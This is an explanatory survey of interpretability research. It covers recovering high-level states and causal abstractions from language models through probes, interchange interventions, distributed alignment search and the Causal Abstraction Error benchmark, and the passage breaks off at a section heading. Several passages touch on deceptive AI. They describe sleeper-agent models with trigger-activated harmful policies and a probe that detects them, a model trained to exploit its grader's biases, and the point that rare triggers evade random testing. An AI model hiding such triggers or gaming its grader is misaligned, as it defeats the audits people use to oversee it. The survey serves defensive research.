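# Extracting high-level states and causal structure from large, changing AI models, and what can be recognised in real time

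## What does it mean to find high-level states in a running AI model?

Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained neural networks to explain what the networks do. One of their aims is to find a network's high-level states, meaning a short list of conditions it can be in, such as "still counting" or "finished counting", and the rules for how it moves from one to another. Data for this is plentiful, because anyone who has a copy of a network can record every number it computes, then run it again with any of those numbers altered.

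The record on its own explains little, which a post from the Stanford AI Lab calls something of a paradox. A deep learning model is a closed system in which every cause can be inspected, but stepping through its arithmetic does not reveal whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, make a similar point about complex systems in general, including brains. They illustrate a good high-level description with a computer executing the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on a and b, not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors. A physicist with perfect data on the electrons could predict everything the machine does without recognising that it was adding.

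### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers set during training that stay the same while it runs. Most current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. One example is Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, as well as 93 layers, activations 7,168 numbers wide and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. With one activation per layer, that makes about 667,000 numbers per token, and the model can take in about a million tokens at once.

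*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the usual picture of how the layers fit together. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token's vector separately. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, attention turns it into h′ = h + Attn(h), and the vector that leaves the layer is h′ + MLP(h′). The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added, so researchers can ask how much each component contributed.

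Some of the newest models don't use a plain running sum. According to Kimi (2026), layers in K3 selectively retrieve representations from earlier layers instead of simply accumulating them all. Tools that assume a running sum need to be rechecked on these models.

At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those scores, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. Each run reuses vectors computed from earlier tokens. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the system first processes the whole prompt and then generates token by token, keeping these vectors in a cache. The cache is separate from the weights and, with ordinary attention, grows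 with the text. In 69 of K3's 93 layers, a different mechanism compresses the past into a fixed-size store. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model with the same component, describes how this mechanism compares each new token's value with what the store already holds and writes in the difference.

A language model has an exact rule for moving from one step to the next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) writes it as S′ = T(S, x), where the present cache S and the incoming token x together determine the next cache S′. Chance enters only when the software picks the token. Two prompts can differ in some detail that no later output depends on and still leave different caches. This makes it hard to accept the claim in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) that the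 cache is a minimal summary of the past. Interpretability researchers hope to find states that are much smaller than the cache and leave such details out.

### Change across layers, tokens and versions

Papers on the "dynamics" of language models can mean quite different things by the word, depending on what they treat as time.

Some researchers follow a single token up through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat the residual stream this way and find that its individual numbers vary smoothly from layer to layer. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted one linear rule per topic to predict each layer's vector from the one before. On a model with 3 billion weights, the rule was off by about 18% on average. But much of that accuracy comes from neighbouring layers holding similar vectors. On the five topics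 where they also tried predicting no change at all between layers, that prediction was off by 24.5% and the fitted rule by 19%. The rule also did badly at the first layer, where text comes in, and noticeably worse than average at the last, where the prediction takes shape. Even a perfect rule of this kind would describe only the computation behind one token, not the sentence after it.

Most people who ask what state a model is in are asking about change across tokens. A stage in a task, a plan or a suspicion about the user can last for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The cache and the text itself, which the model takes in again as input, carry these states forward.

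The rule T itself changes across versions, when a developer alters the weights or the design. Moonshot released the weights of K3 on July 27, 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 24 of the successor's 93 layers use a different kind of attention. In K3 those layers drew on the whole preceding text, but in K3.1 Pro a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for them at each step. A correct description of K3's states might carry over to K3.1 Pro, but nothing guarantees it. Smaller updates matter too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user, arise during fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after its main training.

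### What makes a group of configurations a state

In a simple example, the low-level model is a counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then wraps round to 0. It has six possible configurations, and each input "1" adds one. Its transition law is the rule that gives the next configuration from the current one and the input. In a language model, the corresponding law is T.

A high-level model has fewer values. To connect it with the counter, someone has to supply an abstraction map, a rule that assigns each low-level configuration to a high-level value. Here are two candidate maps and what happens to each on the input "1".

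| Counter | Next | Parity | Next parity | Size | Next size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | even | odd | below 3 | below 3 |
| 1 | 2 | odd | even | below 3 | below 3 |
| 2 | 3 | even | odd | below 3 | 3 or more |
| 3 | 4 | odd | even | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| 4 | 5 | even | odd | 3 or more | 3 or more |
| 5 | 0 | odd | even | 3 or more | below 3 |

Grouping the counter's values into even and odd gives a proper two-state machine, because every even value goes to an odd one and every odd value to an even one. A person who knows only the current parity can predict the parity at every later step. Grouping the values by whether they are below 3 does not work, because the counter stays below 3 after 0 but not after 2, so the label "below 3" does not determine the next label.

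Grouping the counter's values by size does not give a probabilistic law either. For such a law to hold, every configuration in a group must have the same chance of moving to each of the other groups. If all six values are equally likely, the counter stays in its group two times out of three, but its chance of staying at any given step depends on its exact value. A counter that has just wrapped round to 0 is certain to stay below 3 at the next step, and one that has already stayed twice is certain to leave. An observer could predict the size label perfectly by remembering how long ago it last changed, but that amounts to working out the counter's exact value, so the high-level model would again need all six states.

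Rosas and colleagues build on a general method from computational mechanics for avoiding such bad groupings. Two histories belong to the same state exactly when they give the same probabilities for everything that could come later, so a state keeps all the information that makes a difference to the future and nothing else. This is a good working definition of a state, but someone must first choose which future matters. Predicting the future of the parity label takes only two states, while predicting the future of the size label takes six.

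The counter also has more than one correct summary. Grouping 0 with 3, 1 with 4 and 2 with 5 gives a three-state machine that works just as well as parity. Putting all six values into one group is also correct, but it gives no information about which value the counter holds.

A researcher studying a real network starts with hundreds of thousands of unlabelled numbers per token and has to find the grouping and the law together.

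### Recognising a pattern and modelling what follows

The standard tool for detecting a property in an activation is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property from the numbers at a given layer. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews how linguists and computer scientists used probes to investigate whether a layer contains, for example, grammatical information. Running a probe while the model is producing text is a form of real-time pattern recognition, because it reports whether a known pattern is present as the text is produced. This takes little computation, but that doesn't mean the error rate in live use is low.

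Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then follows a harmful hidden policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues took pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". They used no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. Their explanation was that the two kinds of input are so far apart in the model's activations that many directions would separate them.

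That is an excellent alarm, but it doesn't explain how the trigger produces the harmful policy or predict what the model will do ten tokens later. Even if a probe reads "below 3" without error from the activations of a network that implements the counter, that label is still not a state of any two-state machine. High accuracy also doesn't show that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues stress that an activation can hold leftover information that no later layer uses. A probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the property.

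A transition model must also specify what follows from each state and what would follow an intervention, which means setting part of the system to a chosen value. Parity meets this requirement too, because replacing an even value with any odd value makes the next value even. "Set the counter below 3" is not a well-defined instruction, because setting it to 0 and setting it to 2 lead to different groups. A formal test for a network uses the same idea but needs more machinery.

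*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends, on average across many contexts, to make the model produce now or later. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, to count to five and introspect. As the count went on, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. These readouts look like states. To treat them as a transition model, one would also want to know what turns "halfway" into "done", and whether the model would stop early if someone wrote "done" into its activations at the number two. The list of words can't answer these questions, but an intervention on the activations could.

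The most obvious practical use of a transition model is prediction. A correct one could show that a run is two steps away from trouble and what would divert it, whereas an alarm can fire only once its pattern is present. Auditors, who check a model before or after release, also want transition models because behavioural tests are limited. Such tests can confirm that a model has a capability, as Barez and colleagues point out, but they cannot verify that it lacks one, and they cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

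The most ambitious reason to look for high-level states is to find out what a system is trying to do. The Jacobian lens gives hints. It turned up "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of its grading system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. But a system's goal shows in what it would do if its current route were blocked. Testing this means intervening and tracking how the system's states change, usually over a long stretch of text, and existing methods are weakest at that. Most methods that trace a circuit (the subset of a network's components behind one behaviour) explain the choice of a single token, and Barez and colleagues say that behaviour unfolding over many tokens remains hard to identify and summarise.

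## When is a high-level causal model a correct description of a network?

Parity qualified as a state of the six-value counter because replacing an even value with any odd one always had the same effect on the next parity. Researchers apply the same idea to neural networks, where nobody can check every configuration by hand. They start by writing both the network and the proposed explanation as structural causal models.

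### Intervening and abstracting in either order

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which computes its value from other variables. Inputs and random noise come from outside the model. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with fixed values and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. A neural network already has this form. Each number in its activations is a variable, and the arithmetic that produces it is its mechanism.

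A high-level causal model is far smaller than the network it explains. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it computes x + y first. The high-level model then has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and an output, S + z. An abstraction map connects this model to the network by specifying which part of the network holds S and which activations there correspond to each value of S.

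Let L(b, i) be the values that the network takes on input b under intervention i, and let H be the high-level model. The abstraction map is τ, and ω is a rule that matches each intervention on the network with one on the high-level model. The explanation is correct if

τ(L(b, i)) = H(τ(b), ω(i)).

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into high-level terms, or translate the input first, make the matching intervention in the high-level model and run that instead. If the high-level model is correct, the two results agree for every input and every intervention that the explanation covers. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this consistency equation the fundamental rule of abstraction. Without interventions, it requires only that the two models give the same output. A lookup table could meet that requirement, so interventions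 are needed to test what happens inside the network.

The condition comes from work on causality in general. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses research on cholesterol to illustrate how it can fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore covers interventions with opposite effects, just as "set the counter below 3" did, so no causal model with total cholesterol as its only variable can be right. By contrast, a physicist can use temperature and pressure to predict what heating does to a gas without following the roughly 10²² particles in each litre.

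Rubenstein and colleagues put few limits on the abstraction map, so a high-level variable need not correspond to any particular part of the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for leftovers, and the value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. They considered this version the cleanest, though they expected looser ones to suit some applications. Lorenz and Tull report that researchers still do not agree on when to use each of several related definitions.

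### Swapping a value between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that tests this condition on neural networks. The experiment replaces some of a network's activations on one input with activations the network produces on another. Arbitrary replacement values would be hard to interpret, because no one knows what high-level values they stand for. This replacement is called an interchange intervention, and for the adding network it goes as follows.

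1. Run the network on the base input (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6) and copy the activation at the place that supposedly holds x + y. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stands for 9.
3. Run the base input again, pasting in the copied activation at that place.
4. Compare the output with the high-level model's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 is only weak evidence for the hypothesis on its own, because each source number is three more than the base number it replaces, so moving any two of them gives 12. The table compares this source with a better one, (2, 4, 7).

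| What the copied activation carries | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If each number runs from 1 to 10, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs.

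Two things can inflate the score. First, the high-level model predicts no change for some swaps, and a place in the network that does nothing will pass those. Geiger and colleagues handled this by singling out "impactful" pairs, in which the swap should change the answer. Second, swaps cannot easily distinguish a sum from its separate terms. A place that stores x and y without adding them would also give 12 in the example.

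Even so, interchange interventions are much more selective than probes. Geiger and colleagues tried both on BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, though the sentences were full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every baker eats no bread". The researchers hypothesised that BERT works out how parts of the two sentences relate, such as their object phrases, before it relates the whole sentences. Probes found the relation between object phrases at nearly every place they looked in the network, but interchange interventions showed that only a few of those places used it to produce the answer.

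The same approach now covers much of interpretability research. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) restates many methods in its terms, including circuit analysis and steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding to its activations.

### How distributed alignment search finds a variable

Swapping whole neurons works only if each variable has its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong otherwise, using a tiny network that computes "p and q" with true coded as 1 and false as 0. The first layer rotates the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees to give two hidden values. The second layer adds these and subtracts 1.8, and a positive result means "true". The network is right on all four inputs.

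Suppose we hypothesise that the first hidden neuron holds p. On the base input p = 0, q = 1, the hidden values are about −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input p = 1, q = 1, the first hidden value is about 0.60. If the hypothesis were correct, copying this value into the base run would make p true and change the answer to "true". But the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The hypothesis fails even though the network does use p. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees puts p and q in separate coordinates. Copying the source's first coordinate into the base run and rotating forward again then gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, a total of 0.08 and the answer "true".

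In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from the high-level model's predictions.

1. The researcher picks a high-level variable, a place in the network and a number of directions, k, in which the variable might be stored. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation.
2. The program runs a base and a source input and rotates both activations.
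3. It replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source, and keeps the rest.
4. It rotates the result back, puts it into the base run and lets the network finish.
5. It compares the network's output with the output that the high-level model predicts for the same swap.
6. It adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, using gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. The network's own weights stay fixed.

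After training on many pairs, the first k coordinates are the best candidate for where the variable is stored. If the k rows of the matrix R are the directions of those coordinates, the new activation is h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base). The swap replaces the base activation's components along those directions with the source's and leaves the rest unchanged. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the unchanged part as a leftover subspace for activity that is irrelevant to the hypothesis. The researcher has to guess k in the original method, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it along with the rotation.

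DAS trains on the hypothesis's own predictions, so its score is most informative on pairs not used in the search. DAS also can't propose a hypothesis, so someone has to supply the high-level model first.

Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% with DAS on two tasks. In one, a small network received two pairs of items and determined whether both pairs matched or neither did. In the other, a language model classified whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, as when "dog" implies "mammal". The two scores had different explanations. In the matching task, the stored value "the first two are equal" did not break down into representations of the two items, so the network had computed the comparison. In the language task, the apparent representation of "dog implies mammal" did break down into one representation for each word, so the network was storing the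 two words together and had not yet computed the relation between them.

### Explanations that hold on some inputs

Trained networks rarely match an explanation on every swap. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended the theory to inexact fits, but intermediate scores are hard to interpret. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading.

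Researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers (x, y and z) from 1 to 10 without error, and used DAS to test several hypotheses at each layer. Up to layer 4, the network stored x, y and z separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first fitted better than the other two orders of adding, probably because a transformer processing y can look back at x but not ahead to z. But it never fitted perfectly at those layers, and even on a task this simple, the change from separate numbers to a total was gradual.

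The hypothesis that a layer holds the full total scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones. This is because moving all three numbers has the same effect as moving their sum, which is also why the adding example was ambiguous. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial because it is always accurate and explains nothing about the steps in between.

To fix this, they let different models explain different inputs. For each model, a program tests every pair of inputs and collects the largest group it can find on which the accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest of these groups to the corresponding model, then repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no other model go to the trivial one. The "strength" of the combined model is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial models, and a stricter threshold usually lowers it.

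On the addition task, combinations of causal models explained more inputs than any single one at thresholds from 90% to 100%, but not at 80%. Pîslar and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When perfect accuracy was required, single causal models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of two covered 75% and another 88%. Some of this gain is automatic, because adding a second model can't reduce the number of inputs covered. The groups of inputs assigned to each model would be more convincing if a rule could predict which group a new input belongs to.

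*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a rule. Its procedure keeps only the inputs that the network gets right, finds a candidate place for a high-level variable, sorts the inputs into "buckets" within which nearly all swaps work in both directions, and trains a classifier to predict the bucket of an unseen input.

Li and colleagues first tried the procedure on GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(A and B) or C". They started from a deliberately crude hypothesis with no intermediate variables, and found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. Sorting the inputs into two buckets explained the intermediate score. "A and B" was always false in one bucket, which makes the final answer the same as C, and always true in the other. The location held only C, so it appeared to hold the final answer whenever the two were equal. They then added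 "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated out A. This eventually gave them the full structure and showed that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". This is a rare case in which failed swaps led researchers to a better explanation, although the task was small and they knew the candidate variables.

The second test used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt listed ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The bucket where the hypothesis held consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the hypothesis failed in the middle of the list. When a classifier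 given only the position selected new inputs, the IIA on those inputs was 90%. It was 98% when the classifier instead used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of more interpretable parts.

The third result is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues looked for the place where Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, stores the language people speak in a given city. They used a version of DAS that tries to leave other facts about the city alone, and its IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping English for English should change nothing, so even a place with no role in the model's answer would score well inside these buckets. The buckets are useful for exposing the explanation's failure, but they don't identify cases where it holds.

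Li and colleagues also note that their method needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from, and that they mostly tested single-variable hypotheses. With several interacting variables, errors could accumulate until no large bucket remains.

### Ten systems with known explanations

All these studies rely on IIA to judge explanations of trained networks, but nobody knows the correct explanations for those networks. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested such measures in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They built ten simulated systems whose correct high-level explanations scientists or engineers already know, wrote out the abstraction map for each, then broke either the system or the explanation in specific ways. A good measure should give the correct version an error near zero and the broken version a clearly higher one.

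| System | Low-level model | High-level explanation | One way they broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | colliding particles | ideal gas law | density too high for the law |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | Lotka–Volterra equations | prey in the equations breed 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat in one dimension | drifting particles | heat equation | no diffusion in the equation |
| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating lattice | heat equation | diffusion ten times too strong |
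| Magnet | atoms with spins | Ising model on a rigid grid | coupling between spins doubled |
| Transformer | weights compiled from a program | the program, which ranks tokens | ranking reversed |
| Fly embryo genes | gene levels in six cells | a signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | wrong cells taken as neighbours |
| Two-bit adder | single wires | arithmetic on whole numbers | OR in place of XOR |
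| Half-adder | transistor voltages | logic gates | OR in place of XOR |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors | gates or instructions | one bit stuck at 0 |

They tested more than thirty measures from four families. Observational measures check whether the explanation reproduces the system's outputs. Functional measures check whether the explanation's outputs respond to input changes in the same way as the system's. Informational measures, such as probe accuracy, assess what the system's internal values encode. Causal measures intervene on the system's internals. One of these, dynamic causal consistency, amounts to the test from the counter example, which requires configurations that share a label now to share one at the next step too.

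A measure passed if its rescaled error was at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. Many measures could not score every system. Informational measures and several functional ones often gave high errors to correct explanations, and others missed too many broken ones. The measures based on causal abstraction could be applied to the most systems and were best at separating correct explanations from broken ones.

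Méloux and colleagues then built six small cases in which the flaw is invisible in ordinary operation or appears only under particular interventions. Measures that never intervene were almost bound to fail on these cases, and none of them detected the flaws consistently. The comparison among causal measures is more informative. The table includes the team's own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), with and without a test of the components the explanation leaves out.

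| Flaw in the explanation | IIA | CAE without the test of left-out parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a resource that affects the prey | missed | missed | caught |
| Ignores a silent backup path to the output | missed | missed | caught |
| Gives the intermediate variable the wrong value | missed | caught | caught |
| Routes the output through a variable that has no effect on it | caught | caught | caught |
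| Is wrong only about states that normal inputs never reach | caught | caught | caught |
| Bypasses a variable that does affect the output | missed | caught | caught |

IIA can miss a wrong intermediate value. Suppose the real system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, while a flawed explanation computes m = 3x and outputs ⅔m + 3. Both give 2x + 3. An interchange intervention replaces m in each model with the value that same model computes for a source input. If the source input is x = 5, the system receives m = 10 and the explanation receives m = 15, so both output 13. The explanation's two errors cancel on every swap. Setting m to the same number in both models exposes the mistake, because with m = 6 the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

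The silent backup path is the clearest argument for testing what an explanation leaves out. In the correct version, x determines m, m determines the output, and two other variables, a and b, do nothing. In the flawed version, the output also turns on whenever exactly one of a and b is on, which never happens in normal operation. Finding this flaw requires intervening on a or b, which the explanation treats as irrelevant, because no intervention on x or m will reveal it. Most explanations of language models involve only a few of a very large number of components, and so treat nearly everything else in the network as irrelevant too.

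CAE combines both kinds of check. Its top-down version works like this:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. For each chosen value, pick at random a low-level configuration that the abstraction map assigns to it.
3. In some trials, also overwrite the left-out variables with random values. The high-level model gets no matching change, because it treats them as irrelevant.
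4. Run both models, translate the low-level result into high-level terms and measure the distance between the two.
5. Average the distance over many trials.

If the explanation is correct, the average distance is close to zero. A bottom-up version picks the low-level intervention first and translates it upwards. Because CAE is an average distance, it can also show an explanation gradually becoming less accurate. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.023, and the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of particles, had an error of 0.014. As the density rose, the ideal gas law got worse first, and at high densities both failed. A high-level model of a network could likewise be correct for some kinds of input and wrong for others.

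For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct explanation from a broken one. Rare errors take more. Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. Longer sequences made this error rarer, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to sequence length. The number did not depend on the size of the transformer. But an explanation that fails on one input in a million would still take on the order of a million random interventions to refute, and a hidden trigger in a language model could easily be rarer than that.

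There is still little evidence that CAE works on real language models. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and its weights came from a compiler, not from training. At most two of the ten have any left-out variables to disturb, so the evidence for that part of the test comes mainly from the six small cases. CAE is also harder to apply than IIA. An interchange intervention only needs a second run to copy activations from, whereas CAE needs a way to invert the abstraction map, so that a researcher can start with a value such as "S = 9" and find activations that map to it. Researchers don't have such a map for most concepts in a large model.

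CAE also takes the abstraction map as given, and a sufficiently contrived map can make a poor explanation pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that even with IIA, several incompatible descriptions of one network can pass. All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, but many transition laws for language models would have to be probabilistic. Researchers have tested probabilistic laws separately, on networks trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, whose states an observer never sees directly.

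## Why does full access to a network not settle what structure it has?

Researchers can read and change every number in a network, and causal abstraction gives them a way to test a proposed explanation. They can still end up with the wrong explanation or none, because standard analyses of those numbers may overlook the structure, incompatible explanations may pass the same test, and a complete search takes too long on all but the smallest networks.

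### Analysing a chip as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. The system was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and one of the ten systems in the benchmark by Méloux and colleagues. An earlier team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, with no noise and no gaps.

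The right high-level description of this chip is a state machine. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, changes a few stored numbers or sends something out, and then fetches the next instruction. Below that level is a hierarchy, in which an arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The table compares what some of the methods found with what the chip does.

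| Method | Finding | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | several "types" of transistor | there is only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 are needed for every game, 186 for only one | no transistor is specialised for a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with screen brightness | a few respond strongly to brightness | the five shown have no direct role in setting it |
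| Average the activity in each region | rhythms like those in brains | the rhythms are by-products |
| Use one region's past to predict another's activity | the registers (small stores) affect the accumulator (another store) | correct, but in Pitfall the method missed the effect in the other direction |
| Compress all activity into six components | some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | correct, but neither signal explains how the chip processes an instruction |

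The second row shows how an intervention can mislead. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. If disabling a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, that transistor belongs to some general-purpose part, such as an adder, that the other two games happened not to need while starting up. A neuroscientist might mistake it for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

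Several of the findings were true, but no method recovered the cycle of fetching and decoding or the hierarchy beneath it. More data could not have fixed this, because the simulation already recorded everything.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to people who study neural networks. Most of these methods involve only observation, and Jonas and Kording ran just three start-up sequences. They think disabling transistors would have been far more informative if they had also controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers can do the equivalent with a language model by choosing its input. Jonas and Kording also point out that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Once someone has guessed a structure, testing it is fairly easy, but the number of possible guesses is enormous. The benchmark by Méloux and colleagues avoided this search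 by starting from the correct explanation.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes an attempt to count every explanation that passes the usual tests, using networks small enough to search thoroughly. In the main example, researchers trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and to accept either. The two methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

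| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some interpretability researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. To test this approach, the team tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

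Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that implements it, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). The team tried this with the two methods in the table. Both fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, with 159 perfect fits in total.

The totals overstate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, as does the same circuit with and without a spare neuron. But one perfect fit for each method is enough to show that a perfect score does not identify the algorithm.

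Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

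The team suggests that a stricter test could help by also requiring evidence that the left-out components have no effect. The Causal Abstraction Error includes such a check, but its benchmark did not measure how many rival explanations pass it.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

We may not need a unique explanation of a network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. By the same standard, any explanation of a network would do if it predicts what the network does and shows how to change it. This is reasonable as long as someone has tested the predictions under the conditions where people will rely on them.

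Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ to a hidden value, copies the hidden value to the output and never uses x₂. In the available data, the two inputs are always equal, both 0 or both 1. A researcher could therefore explain the network as copying x₂ to the hidden value and then to the output. This explanation predicts every output in the data. It also predicts what happens when a researcher sets the hidden value to 0 or 1, so it passes as a valid causal abstraction. But it wrongly treats x₂ as the cause, and when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, it predicts 0 while the network outputs 1.

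A researcher could make this explanation's predictions correct by adding the condition "only when x₁ = x₂", but x₂ would still not be the cause of the output.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

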